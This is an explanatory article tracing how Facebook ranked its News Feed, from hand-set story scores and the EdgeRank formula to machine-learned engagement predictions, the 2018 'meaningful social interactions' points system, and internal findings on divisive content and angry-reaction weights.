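# Facebook's News Feed ranking: from EdgeRank to machine-learned engagement prediction

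## How did Facebook's first News Feed formula, EdgeRank, work?

News Feed, renamed Feed in 2022, is the personalized list of posts on Facebook's home page. It collects posts from a user's friends, from groups the user has joined and from Pages (public profiles of businesses, publications or celebrities) the user follows. To order these posts, Facebook staff first set scores by hand, then moved to a short formula called EdgeRank, and around 2011 replaced that with machine-learned models.

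Facebook has to rank posts because there are far more of them than anyone reads. At a press event in August 2013, Facebook said about 1,500 posts could appear in a typical user's feed. Chapman (2013), in *Facebook tunes ranking of stories in news feeds*, reported that the top 300 were shown. Accounts of the event differ on the period the 1,500 covers. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* gives 1,500 posts per visit, while Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* gives a median of 1,500 a day. On either account, about four in five posts were not shown.

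In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018) defined ranking for Facebook as the process of organizing posts so that a user sees the most relevant ones at the top. Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, described the ideal in Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products* as taking everything that anyone published today and picking the ten items "that were the most meaningful to know". Relevance is hard to observe, but server logs do record engagement, meaning the actions that users take on posts, such as likes, comments, reshares, clicks and time spent viewing. Since the feed's early years, Facebook has used engagement as a proxy metric, which is a measurable quantity that an organization optimizes in place of a goal it cannot measure directly.

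### Before the formula: turning knobs

In its first two years, Facebook was essentially a directory of profile pages. According to Time, its engineers noticed that people were using a page that listed when each friend had last changed their profile, then visiting those profiles to see what was new. News Feed, which launched in September 2006, let users see these changes without visiting each profile. The announcement promised that users would know "when your crush is single again".

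Many users hated News Feed when it launched (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*). Protest groups with names like "Students Against Facebook News Feed" gathered hundreds of thousands of members. The complaint was about privacy, and on 8 September 2006 Facebook added settings that let people keep particular actions out of the feed, such as leaving a group or removing a relationship status (Facebook, 2006). The feed was also leaving things out, though this was less obvious to users. Cox later said that even then there was too much material to show everyone everything.

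The first scoring system was crude. Engineers assigned points to each type of story, largely by intuition, and multiplied the points by the number of friends involved. In Time's example, a photo might be worth 5 points and joining a group 1 point, so a photo involving two friends would score 10 and rank just above the news that nine friends had joined the same group. "We would just make all these arbitrary judgments," recalled Ari Steinberg, who managed the News Feed team. Cox called the work "turning knobs". MarTech reports that he and a colleague turned photos up a little, or stories from outside apps down a little, in response to angry emails and conversations with users.

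A score of this kind counts all friends equally, but the company already had the idea of giving some friends more weight. *Providing a newsfeed based on user affinity for entities and monitored actions* (Bosworth and Cox, 2013), a patent whose application dates from August 2006, describes scoring each story by the viewer's closeness to the people in it and by the type of action it reports, with a decay factor that reduces the value of old interactions. Closeness depends on behaviour as well as on declared relationships. In one example, a man's feed puts news of his brother above news of his wife because he looks at his brother's content more often. The patent contains all the ingredients of EdgeRank, but it is evidence of what engineers had thought of and only weak evidence of what was running on the site.

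### The formula

After Facebook opened the site to Pages and launched its advertising system in November 2007, more posts competed for space, and the company responded with EdgeRank. Outsiders learned how it worked in April 2010, when two Facebook engineers presented it at f8, the company's developer conference, according to Social Media Today's *The Complete Facebook Success Formula Every Marketer Should Know*.

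The formula has its own vocabulary. An item that can appear in the feed, such as a photo, a link or a status update (a short text post), is an object. Any interaction with an object is an edge. Posting the object creates the first edge, and each like, comment or tag adds another. The score of an object for a particular viewer is then:

**EdgeRank score = sum over all edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)**

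Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person or Page behind the edge. Facebook inferred it from behaviour. Private messages and frequent visits to a friend's profile raise it, according to *Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012), a study of EdgeRank in *New Media & Society*. Weight depends on the type of edge, so a comment can count for more than a like. Time decay reduces an edge's value as it ages.

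Because the three factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them leaves the edge with very little weight. A comment from a best friend counts for little once it is old enough, and so does a new comment from someone the viewer never interacts with. But the disclosed formula adds the edges together, with no cap on the total.

Published accounts disagree about affinity. Bucher describes it as a relation between the viewer and the item's creator. Michael Bernstein, an MIT researcher whose explanation appears in *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010), describes it as a relation between the viewer and everyone who has an edge to the item. In his version, if one friend posts photos and another comments on them, Facebook considers the viewer's closeness to both. Bernstein's version fits a sum over edges better, because in Bucher's every edge on a post would have the same affinity.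 It also explains why people saw photos by near-strangers in their feeds after a close friend had commented on them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, because Facebook never published the real ones. Suppose posting a status update has a weight of 1, posting a photo 2 and commenting 3. Affinity and decay range from 0 to 1. A viewer opens the feed, and three posts are eligible.

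| Post | Edge | Affinity × weight × decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | A close friend posted it some time ago | 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 | 0.90 |
| | An acquaintance has just commented | 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| | **Total for photo A** | | **1.44** |
| Status B | An acquaintance has just posted it | 0.2 × 1 × 1.0 | **0.20** |
| Photo C | Another close friend posted it recently | 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 | **1.62** |

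The viewer sees photo C first, then photo A, then status B. If an engineer doubles the weight of a comment from 3 to 6, the acquaintance's comment adds 1.08 to photo A's score instead of 0.54. Photo A's score rises to 1.98, which moves it above photo C, while the other two scores stay the same. The top of the feed changes even though nobody involved has done anything differently and the viewer is no closer to any of them.

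With the comment weight back at 3, even a photo by a complete stranger can rank first, provided the viewer has permission to see it. The stranger's own edge adds nothing because the affinity is zero, but a new comment from a close friend adds 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.43, which puts the photo at the top. Several comments from people the viewer is less close to can have the same effect. Five new comments from acquaintances would add 2.70 to status B, raising its score to 2.90 and moving it from last place to first.

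### Early comments and a circular effect

Bernstein concluded from the sum that "initialization matters." If a user's old school friends are the first to comment on a post, its score rises for other school friends because they have some affinity with the commenters. Those friends then see the post and comment too. If friends from graduate school had commented first, the post would have spread among that group instead.

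Newcomers had trouble getting the interactions they needed to be seen, because few friends saw their posts. Weber (2010), in *Facebook News Feed Settings*, tested the feed for a month for the Daily Beast, using a new account for a man named Phil and volunteers as his friends. *How Facebook decides what to show you* quotes the result that most of the volunteers saw none of Phil's posts in their feeds, though he posted several times a day for a week. This changed only when Weber told some of them to interact with him.

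Bucher measured how selective the ranking was on a personal account in March and April 2011. At the time, Facebook offered a ranked view called Top News and a chronological one called Most Recent. On one day in April, Most Recent showed 280 stories, while Top News showed 45 over the same period, or 16 percent as many. Excluding stories that appeared only in Top News, typically of the form "X commented on Y's photo", the figure was about 12 percent. Posts less than three hours old had a 40 to 50 percent chance of being selected. In a separate sample of 42 posts, only three of the friends' stories had no likes or comments.

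Bucher's observations fit a formula that adds up edges and discounts old ones, but they are not a test of it. They come from a single account, and posts at the top of a feed collect more comments because people see them there. A snapshot therefore cannot show whether comments raised a post's position or its position attracted the comments. Bucher may also have been looking at the first months of EdgeRank's successor. MarTech reported in August 2013 that Facebook had stopped using the name EdgeRank internally about two and a half years earlier, around early 2011.

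### What Facebook disclosed and what marketers guessed

Facebook disclosed the shape of the calculation. MarketingSherpa's *Social Media Marketing* calls it the "unweighted" version of the formula, which is a fair description. The company kept back the weights, the rate of decay and the method for computing affinity, and Bucher thought it safe to assume that there were other factors too. (Outsiders did eventually see point values from inside Facebook, but those belong to a different metric, adopted in 2018.)

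Marketers wanted the missing numbers, and a trade in "News Feed Optimization" grew up around them. Much of its advice was guesswork. The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about Facebook's EdgeRank* (2011) ranked photos and videos above links, links above status updates, and comments above every other kind of interaction, but acknowledged having no clear-cut data for the order of post types. Bucher also ranked comments above likes because they take more effort, but noted that this was an assumption. The assumption is plausible, and the 2006 patent application gives a similar example, in which emailing someone may count for more than looking at their profile. But no published weights confirm it or the 3 to 1 ratio between comments and status updates in the example above.

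Some people tried to estimate the weights from data. An analysis reported in Poynter's *For links posted to Facebook, comments lead to clickthroughs* found that an average link received about 3 clicks for each like and almost 15 for each comment. This was read as a sign that comments increase a post's visibility much more than likes do. The inference is weak because the same figures would appear if comments had no special weight and were about a fifth as common as likes.

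Bucher also suggested that Facebook might have adjusted the weights to serve its own interests. When it wanted people to try a new feature, such as Places or Questions, interactions with that feature would probably count for more. This too is conjecture, though the formula would have allowed it.

### Limits of the formula

EdgeRank was more orderly than the knobs of 2006, but people at Facebook still chose its weights, such as how much a comment counted relative to a like. The formula had no step for checking those choices.

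EdgeRank also applied the same few factors to everyone. According to Time, the system before 2011 treated all users as if they enjoyed photos, so even people who never clicked on photos got them. But Cox told reporters that under EdgeRank, people who played a lot of games on Facebook could see more about games. Both accounts can be true if affinity explains the difference. A viewer could have a high affinity for a game's Page or for friends who played, even if photos and links each had a fixed weight for all users.

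A more serious gap is that the disclosed formula has no term for negative reactions. Every edge either adds to the score or adds nothing, and a furious comment counts the same as a delighted one. The patent lists ordering stories by a prediction of what the user will do next as one option among several, but the 2010 formula works from past interactions and doesn't estimate whether the viewer will dislike a post. Facebook said it added such an estimate in a September 2012 revision, by which time EdgeRank was no longer in use.

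EdgeRank also didn't measure whether people were glad to have seen a post. In a 2013 study by Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, which Time describes, people said they would "like" a friend's baby picture out of obligation and then immediately hide it, hoping to see fewer baby pictures. EdgeRank would have counted the like as an edge, but its formula didn't include hiding. The opposite error, missing a post that someone valued, is harder to spot. Carrigan (2016), in *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*, quotes Mosseri on posts "that you loved and you were excited about, but you didn't actually interact with". Such a post got no edge from the reader who loved it, so its score depended on the edge its author created by posting it, which lost weight over time.

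## How does the machine-learned feed turn predictions into a ranking?

The machine-learned models that replaced EdgeRank around early 2011 had far more weights than EdgeRank. In August 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, told MarTech that there were as many as "100,000 individual weights in the model that produces News Feed." That is too many for engineers to set by hand, as they could with EdgeRank's few weights. Instead, a machine-learning system fits the weights to records of what users did with posts they saw in the past, adjusting them until the model's predictions match the records as closely as possible.

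EdgeRank added up past interactions, while the new system used them to predict what a particular user would do next. Backstrom said that for every post, Facebook estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely they were to hide it, then considered whether showing it would be "a net positive". A close friend's comment would raise a post's score only to the extent that such comments had tended to accompany likes. Hides now counted against a post, and recent hides counted more than old ones.

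The models still used affinity, weight and time decay, along with many other inputs. Affinity now had categories and sub-categories. The models considered which types of post a user interacted with most, both overall and from each friend, so the feed could leave out photos for someone who never clicked on them. They also considered how strangers responded to a post. Backstrom said that if Facebook showed a post to 100 people and only a couple of them interacted with it, it might not show the post to the next user. Users with slow internet connections could see more text updates. Clicks on ads could also influence the feed, although a separate algorithm chose the ads.

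Facebook announced two further changes that month. The first, story bumping, gave posts another chance to be seen if a user had not scrolled down far enough to reach them and they were still getting likes and comments. Engineers had to build a service that recorded which posts each person had seen. According to The Next Web's *Facebook details 'Story Bumping' and other News Feed algorithms* (2013), the share of stories that people read rose from 57 to 70 percent in tests. Likes, comments and shares on friends' stories rose by 5 percent, and interactions with stories from Pages by 8 percent. The second change, last actor, tracked a user's 50 most recent interactions and moved up posts by the people involved in them.

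The list of predictions grew over the following years. Nieman Lab (2017) quotes a company explanation that includes how long a user will spend reading a story and the chances that they will comment on it, watch a video to the end, or call the story informative if asked. Clicks and likes don't directly record whether a user finds a story informative. The system then combined these predictions into one number per story.

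### From a thousand posts to a ranked list

In January 2021 Facebook published a technical account of how its system ranked posts. More than 2 billion people used the site, and each had more than 1,000 new candidate posts a day on average. The system had to rank them in the second or so that the feed takes to load, so it worked in stages and saved the models that needed the most computation for the later ones. Facebook gives the example of a user called Juan. When he opens the app, the posts waiting for him are a friend's dog photo, another friend's running video, an article from a Page and some recipes from a cooking group.

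1. The system gathers the inventory, which is every undeleted post that Juan's friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since his last login. It also brings back some older posts. Unread bumping returns posts that the system ranked for Juan in earlier sessions but that he never saw. Comment bumping returns posts he did see, if they have since started an interesting conversation among his friends.

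2. Many machines working in parallel make predictions about the candidates. They use multitask neural networks, which are networks that learn to predict several actions at once, so that patterns useful for predicting comments can also help with predicting shares. The inputs include the type of post, Juan's habits and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network has learned to use as a compact description of a post or a person.

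3. Integrity processes determine which measures against problematic content, if any, apply to each post. One such measure is a demotion, which lowers a post's score without removing the post.

4. A lightweight model picks out about 500 posts. Facebook calls this stage pass 0. The model needs high recall, meaning that it should let through nearly all the posts that the stronger models would have placed near the top, because the later passes rank only the posts it keeps.

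5. In pass 1, the main scoring pass, more powerful neural networks score each of the roughly 500 posts independently, and the system sorts the posts by score. Most of the personalization happens here.

6. Pass 2 adjusts the order for variety, so that Juan doesn't get several videos in a row. This has to come last, because nobody can tell whether a video follows two others until there is a provisional order.

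*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, a companion piece for general readers by Lada, Wang and Yan, adds that the models' predictions often favor different posts. Juan may be more likely to like the running video but more likely to comment on the article. Ranking by each model's predictions alone would produce a different feed, so pass 1 needs a rule for combining them.

### The value formula

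Facebook's rule is a weighted sum:

**V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ**

V is the value score, the single number the system uses to order posts. Each Y is a prediction about one kind of action. Y₁ might be the probability that Juan will like the post, Y₂ the probability that he will comment on it, and so on up to Yₖ, where k is the number of actions. Each w is a weight that sets how much the corresponding action counts towards the score. These weights are separate from the many thousands inside the prediction models.

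In Facebook's full notation, every V, w and Y also carries the subscripts i, j and t, for the post, the viewer and the time. The same post therefore has a different score for each viewer, and a different one an hour later. Each prediction is itself a function of the post's characteristics:

**Y = f(x₁, x₂, … x_C)**

Here x₁ might be the type of post and x₂ the viewer's relationship to its author. C is the number of characteristics, and f is the function the model has learned from past behaviour.

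If w is the number of points an action earns, and Y is the probability of that action, then the sum V is the number of points the post will earn on average when this viewer sees it. Some predictions are amounts, such as the seconds a user will spend on a video, so their weights also have to convert those amounts into the same points.

Suppose Juan's feed contains a video and an article, with the invented probabilities below. The scores in the last column are based on 1 point for a like and 10 for a comment or a share.

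| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score on likes alone | Score with weights 1, 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.30** | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = **0.60** |
| Article | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = **0.90** |

On likes alone, the video scores much higher. With the second set of weights, the article scores 0.90 and the video 0.60, even though Juan is three times as likely to like the video. The article ranks first only if comments and shares each count for more than four likes.

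Negative weights can account for the other half of Backstrom's calculation. If hiding a post has a weight of −20, and Juan has a 2 percent chance of hiding the article and no chance of hiding the video, the article loses 0.40 points. Its score falls to 0.50, and the video returns to first place.

Engineers can check the models' predictions against the logs. If a model gives many posts a 30 percent chance of a like, users should go on to like about 30 percent of them, and if they don't, the model needs correcting. People at the company choose how much weight each action gets, and they can't check those weights the same way, because no record of behaviour shows whether a comment is worth four likes or ten.

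According to Facebook, one advantage of adding predictions this way is that an action a person rarely takes automatically plays a minimal role in that person's ranking, because its predicted probability is close to zero. This holds only if the action's weight is modest. Juan has only a 5 percent chance of sharing the article, for example, but sharing contributes 0.50 of the article's 0.90 points.

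The weights can also differ from person to person. A like can count for more for people who express themselves more through likes than comments. Facebook said it was still researching how to personalize the weights further from observational data, by giving an action more weight for people whose use of it correlates more strongly with value. Confounding makes this difficult, because a user may comment mostly on close friends' posts but value them because of who wrote them. A heavier comment weight could then promote the wrong posts.

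### Asking users

To set the weights, Facebook asked people what they valued. Its first large effort was the feed quality panel. According to a Slate profile quoted by Lifehacker Australia, the panel began in summer 2014, when Facebook paid several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and give detailed feedback on their feeds. MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reports that the panel had about 600 people, all in the United States, before Facebook extended it to other countries in 2015.

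By February 2016 more than a thousand people were rating their feeds each day, and Facebook was surveying tens of thousands more. Zhang and Chen (2016) explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the survey asked people to rate each story from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see it. People reported a better experience when they were likely both to rate the top stories highly and to engage with them, so Facebook started to rank stories by both probabilities. Zhang and Chen warned that a Page might lose traffic if people clicked on its stories more often than they said they wanted to see them.

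This brought stated preferences into the ranking, but most users don't answer a survey on any given day, and nobody rates every post. Facebook therefore treats a survey answer like any other action that a model can learn to predict. It looks for characteristics that highly rated posts share, then estimates how each user would rate posts they haven't been asked about.

In 2019 Facebook applied the method to a new question: whether a post was "worth your time". *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) described how the company combined signals from the survey answers with information about the post, such as its type, its source and the engagement it had received. The predictions covered links at first, and photos and videos from August. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends, and found that these friends tended to appear in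 the same photos, react to the same posts and check in at the same places. It used these patterns to improve its predictions of everyone else's close friends. In July 2020 it added predictions of what people would not want to see, based on surveys and on actions such as hiding or reporting posts.

Surveys enter the value formula in two ways. A predicted answer can be one of the Ys, with its own weight, and the answers can also guide the weights of other actions. If people rate posts they commented on as worth their time far more often than posts they only liked, Facebook has a reason to give comments more weight. The 2021 account says that Facebook weighs its predictions this way, but it doesn't give the weights or explain how survey answers are converted into them. Someone still has to decide which question to ask and how many likes a "yes" is worth. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News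 Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of more questions that April, including whether people found a post inspirational, and said that engagement would remain one of many types of signal.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey model in more detail. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The model serves Reels, Facebook's short videos, so its numbers don't carry over to Feed, but its design is close to the one above. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks the user to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It reduces the answers to two classes and trains a small model on them. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of likes, viewing and other events. The small model outputs the probability that a user is satisfied with a video. That probability goes into the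 final value formula, where it modestly boosts some videos and demotes others.

Meta first compared its older rules for inferring interests with the survey answers. When those rules marked a video as a match, the person agreed 48.3 percent of the time. The survey model that replaced them raised this figure to 63.2 percent, so people still disagreed with more than a third of its matches. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

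### The feed in 2026

According to an undated Meta page, Feed ranking has over 100 prediction models. The page describes the ones used most, several of which predict more than the viewer's own reaction. One predicts how many more comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it, and another predicts whether the viewer's interactions will encourage a Page's administrator to post more. Predictions that a user will hide or report a post reduce its reach, and by the time the page was written, predictions of an angry reaction did too.

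Meta sorts these models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable, and generally uses the top group most. That group includes predictions of whether a user will click on a post, share it, watch its video or spend time on it. The second group includes predictions of whether the user will like the post, comment on it or find it worth their time. Meta doesn't give the weights, but says the importance of each model varies with the person and the post. For someone who never uses the Like button, time spent reading may be a better sign of a post's value.

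Meta also publishes "system cards", short public descriptions of its AI systems. The card *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated on 24 June 2026, covers posts from friends, groups and Pages that the user follows. The outline has changed little since 2021. The system still gathers an inventory, cuts it to about 500 posts with a lightweight model, makes predictions, sorts by score and mixes the types of content. But the card's list of predictions opens with four about scrolling past or skipping things. One of these uses the number of times in the past week that the user quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts. Others use the number of seconds the user has spent on status updates, or the number of videos watched for more than 30 seconds.

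The card is poor evidence that Meta now cares more about skipping and viewing than about likes and comments. Meta describes the entries as "some of the significant predictions", so a prediction may be significant even if it isn't listed. The card also gives no weights, and without them the number of predictions about skipping doesn't show how much skipping affects the order, because a single prediction about sharing could outweigh a dozen of them.

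A second system handles posts from accounts the user does not follow. Unlike EdgeRank, a prediction model can score a stranger's post that none of the user's friends have interacted with, because it can use the post's topic, its format and other people's responses to it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a card with the same date, lists predictions of how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or click the "X" that hides it. According to Meta's page on ranking, the system adds recommended posts after it has scored posts from the user's connections, and inserts ads last.

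Users can also correct the predictions. The "Show more" and "Show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and of others like it. Meta has acknowledged that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same, so the buttons provide information that likes don't. But the reason for a click can be unclear. A user who clicks "Show less" on a friend's holiday photo may want fewer posts from that friend, fewer posts about holidays or fewer photos.

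In October 2026 Meta extended its "Your Algorithm" controls from Instagram to Facebook, where they apply to both Feed and Reels. According to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), users can add to or remove from the interests the system has inferred for them, or type a request in ordinary language. After a user clicks "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked.

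Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, interpret the requests. In an announcement quoted in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026), Meta says these models can take in the "interests, context, and intent behind natural language" and that recommendations change within the same session. The quoted passages don't explain where a request enters the ranking. It could be another input to the prediction models, a direct change to the scores like the one that "Show less" makes, or a filter on which posts the system gathers. If a user asks for fewer posts about politics, a filter would remove them altogether, while a lower score would still let one through if the other predictions for it were high enough.

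## What did the 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change reward, and what happened?

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", Fortune (2018) reported. Facebook used the phrase internally as the name of a metric, MSI, which awards points for likes, comments, reshares and other interactions.

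The feed still ranked posts by a weighted sum of predictions. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those posts higher. Pages would lose space, especially if people rarely reacted to their posts or commented on them. Live videos could do well because they drew six times as many interactions as regular videos. Facebook would still demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

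### Two motives

Facebook publicly justified the change as good for users' well-being. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends*, Zuckerberg cited research linking contact with people we care about to long-term happiness and health. He wrote that passively reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good". He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

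Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in engagement, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the reason.

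The two motives can be compatible. An employee in a training video mentioned both, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But they conflict when an interaction is unpleasant, because a quarrel under a post adds comments even if no one feels better for it.

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, and were the basis of the Journal's 2021 series, the Facebook Files. A group of 17 US news organizations obtained redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress. The documents covered several subjects, including ranking. The first batch Gizmodo published had 28 files on the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, introduced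 the second batch, which had 37 files about ranking.

### The points

Facebook's staff had a little over a month at the end of 2017 to decide how much weight to give each action. CNN's Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also based the weights on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, using these to estimate how many more original posts people would write as a result.

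Hagey and Horwitz give these values:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invite | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

According to Metz, a "significant" comment had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Sources differ on some of the point values. Metz puts an RSVP at 15 points, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 for a comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. Facebook revised the metric several times, which may explain the differences.

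Before any multipliers, a baby photo with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 200 + 60 = 260 points. A post about a local tax with 40 likes, 30 angry reactions and 20 significant comments would earn 40 + 150 + 600 = 790 points, three times as many from fewer than half as many interactions. About three quarters of the tax post's points come from comments, which, as in EdgeRank, count the same whether they are insults or compliments.

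Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the people interacting were. Metz gives multipliers of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If all the interactions on the tax post were between strangers, its total would fall to 237. The baby photo would stay at 260 if interactions between friends kept their full value. The multipliers served the metric's public purpose more directly than any other part of it.

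A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a "significant amount of internal and external research" led to MSI, and that the company tested it three times on a subset of users before launch. She also said MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society objected that the internal note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. This is a serious gap, because people may value comments from friends in general and still dislike a particular argument.

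### A metric and a ranking system

Facebook used the points to measure the change's success by adding up interactions that had already happened. The weights in the ranking system apply to predictions and may differ from 1, 5 and 30. News reports often treat the two sets of numbers as the same.

Facebook's employees also used "MSI" for both the metric and part of the ranking system. A leaked Facebook post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, lists MSI among the "core growth metrics" for judging a test and proposes removing a model called "Downstream Share MSI" from the ranking. In practice the two were closely tied, because if managers judge ranking changes by MSI, engineers have a reason to choose weights that raise it.

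Downstream MSI is the number of interactions a post is likely to gather as it passes along a chain of reshares. Suppose Ana posts a rumor, her friend Ben reshares it, and Ben's friend Cara opens her feed. The ordinary predictions cover what Cara will do, and downstream MSI also covers what other people will do if she reshares the rumor.

In an invented example, Cara's own likes and comments are worth 0.7 points on average. She has a 5 percent chance of resharing the rumor, which would bring in 60 more points from other people. The downstream part adds 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 points, so most of the 3.7-point total has nothing to do with whether Cara enjoys the post.

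For Cara, the rumor is also a deep reshare, because she isn't Ana's friend and doesn't follow her. Reshares took up a lot of the feed. In a December 2019 report described by CBS News, a Facebook researcher wrote that people were twice as likely to see reshared content as content from Pages they had chosen to follow.

### What Facebook's staff found

The strongest evidence is about activity. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests Facebook ran in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The tests were experiments, so they are good evidence that the change caused these effects.

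An even more favorable research note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, credits MSI with increases in likes, comments, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed. The two accounts seem to disagree about time spent, though people may have spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. The benefits varied by country and faded. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mix of MSI and more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions, or visits to the site.

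Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Hagey and Horwitz mention no comparison group, so something other than the ranking may have contributed. A memo did record one benefit, that people found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook by email that MSI was rewarding divisive content. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they would have been worth 480,000 points before multipliers. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble spreading.

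Peretti had a business reason to complain in his email, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46 percent over the same period, so divisive content did not protect every publisher.

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a provocative headline could produce both the clicks and the negative comments under any ranking system.

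Political parties complained too. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The Polish figure is only the team's own estimate, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its tone. But the team knew why it chose its posts, so its account is still useful evidence about incentives.

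Hagey and Horwitz cite much weaker evidence from Spain. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in fall 2017. This period began before MSI and followed a national crisis, so the rise can't be attributed to ranking.

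Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman. That is a good answer to the claim that MSI created polarization, but the parties made the narrower claim that MSI had changed which posts succeeded on Facebook. The longer history of polarization doesn't settle whether it did.

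Company researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This is another correlation and doesn't show that the ranking was the cause, because people may reshare shocking stories however Facebook ranks them. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

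Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied a sample of the Pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of posts was 15.5 percent higher than their model predicted it would have been without the change. The number of political posts barely changed. Non-political Pages probably posted less, perhaps because they were reaching fewer people. Zaman and colleagues infer instead that Facebook filtered out non-political posts, but they counted what these Pages and groups published, whether or not anyone saw it, and ranking can't remove posts from that count.

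### The angry reaction

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions in 2016. From 2017, the ranking algorithm counted each as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing the Post's findings, explains that Facebook saw the extra step needed to choose an emoji as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. One employee asked at the time whether the weight would produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

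The 2018 points system also gave an angry reaction 5 points. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An internal memo from January 2020 records a cut from 5 points to 1.5, according to CBS News. That July, staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", then proposed a further cut. They settled on zero, and Facebook made the change that fall.

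In the example above, these cuts reduce the value of the 30 angry reactions from 150 points to 45, then to zero. The tax post's total falls from 790 to 685, then to 640. It still scores well above the baby photo because its comments are still worth 600 points.

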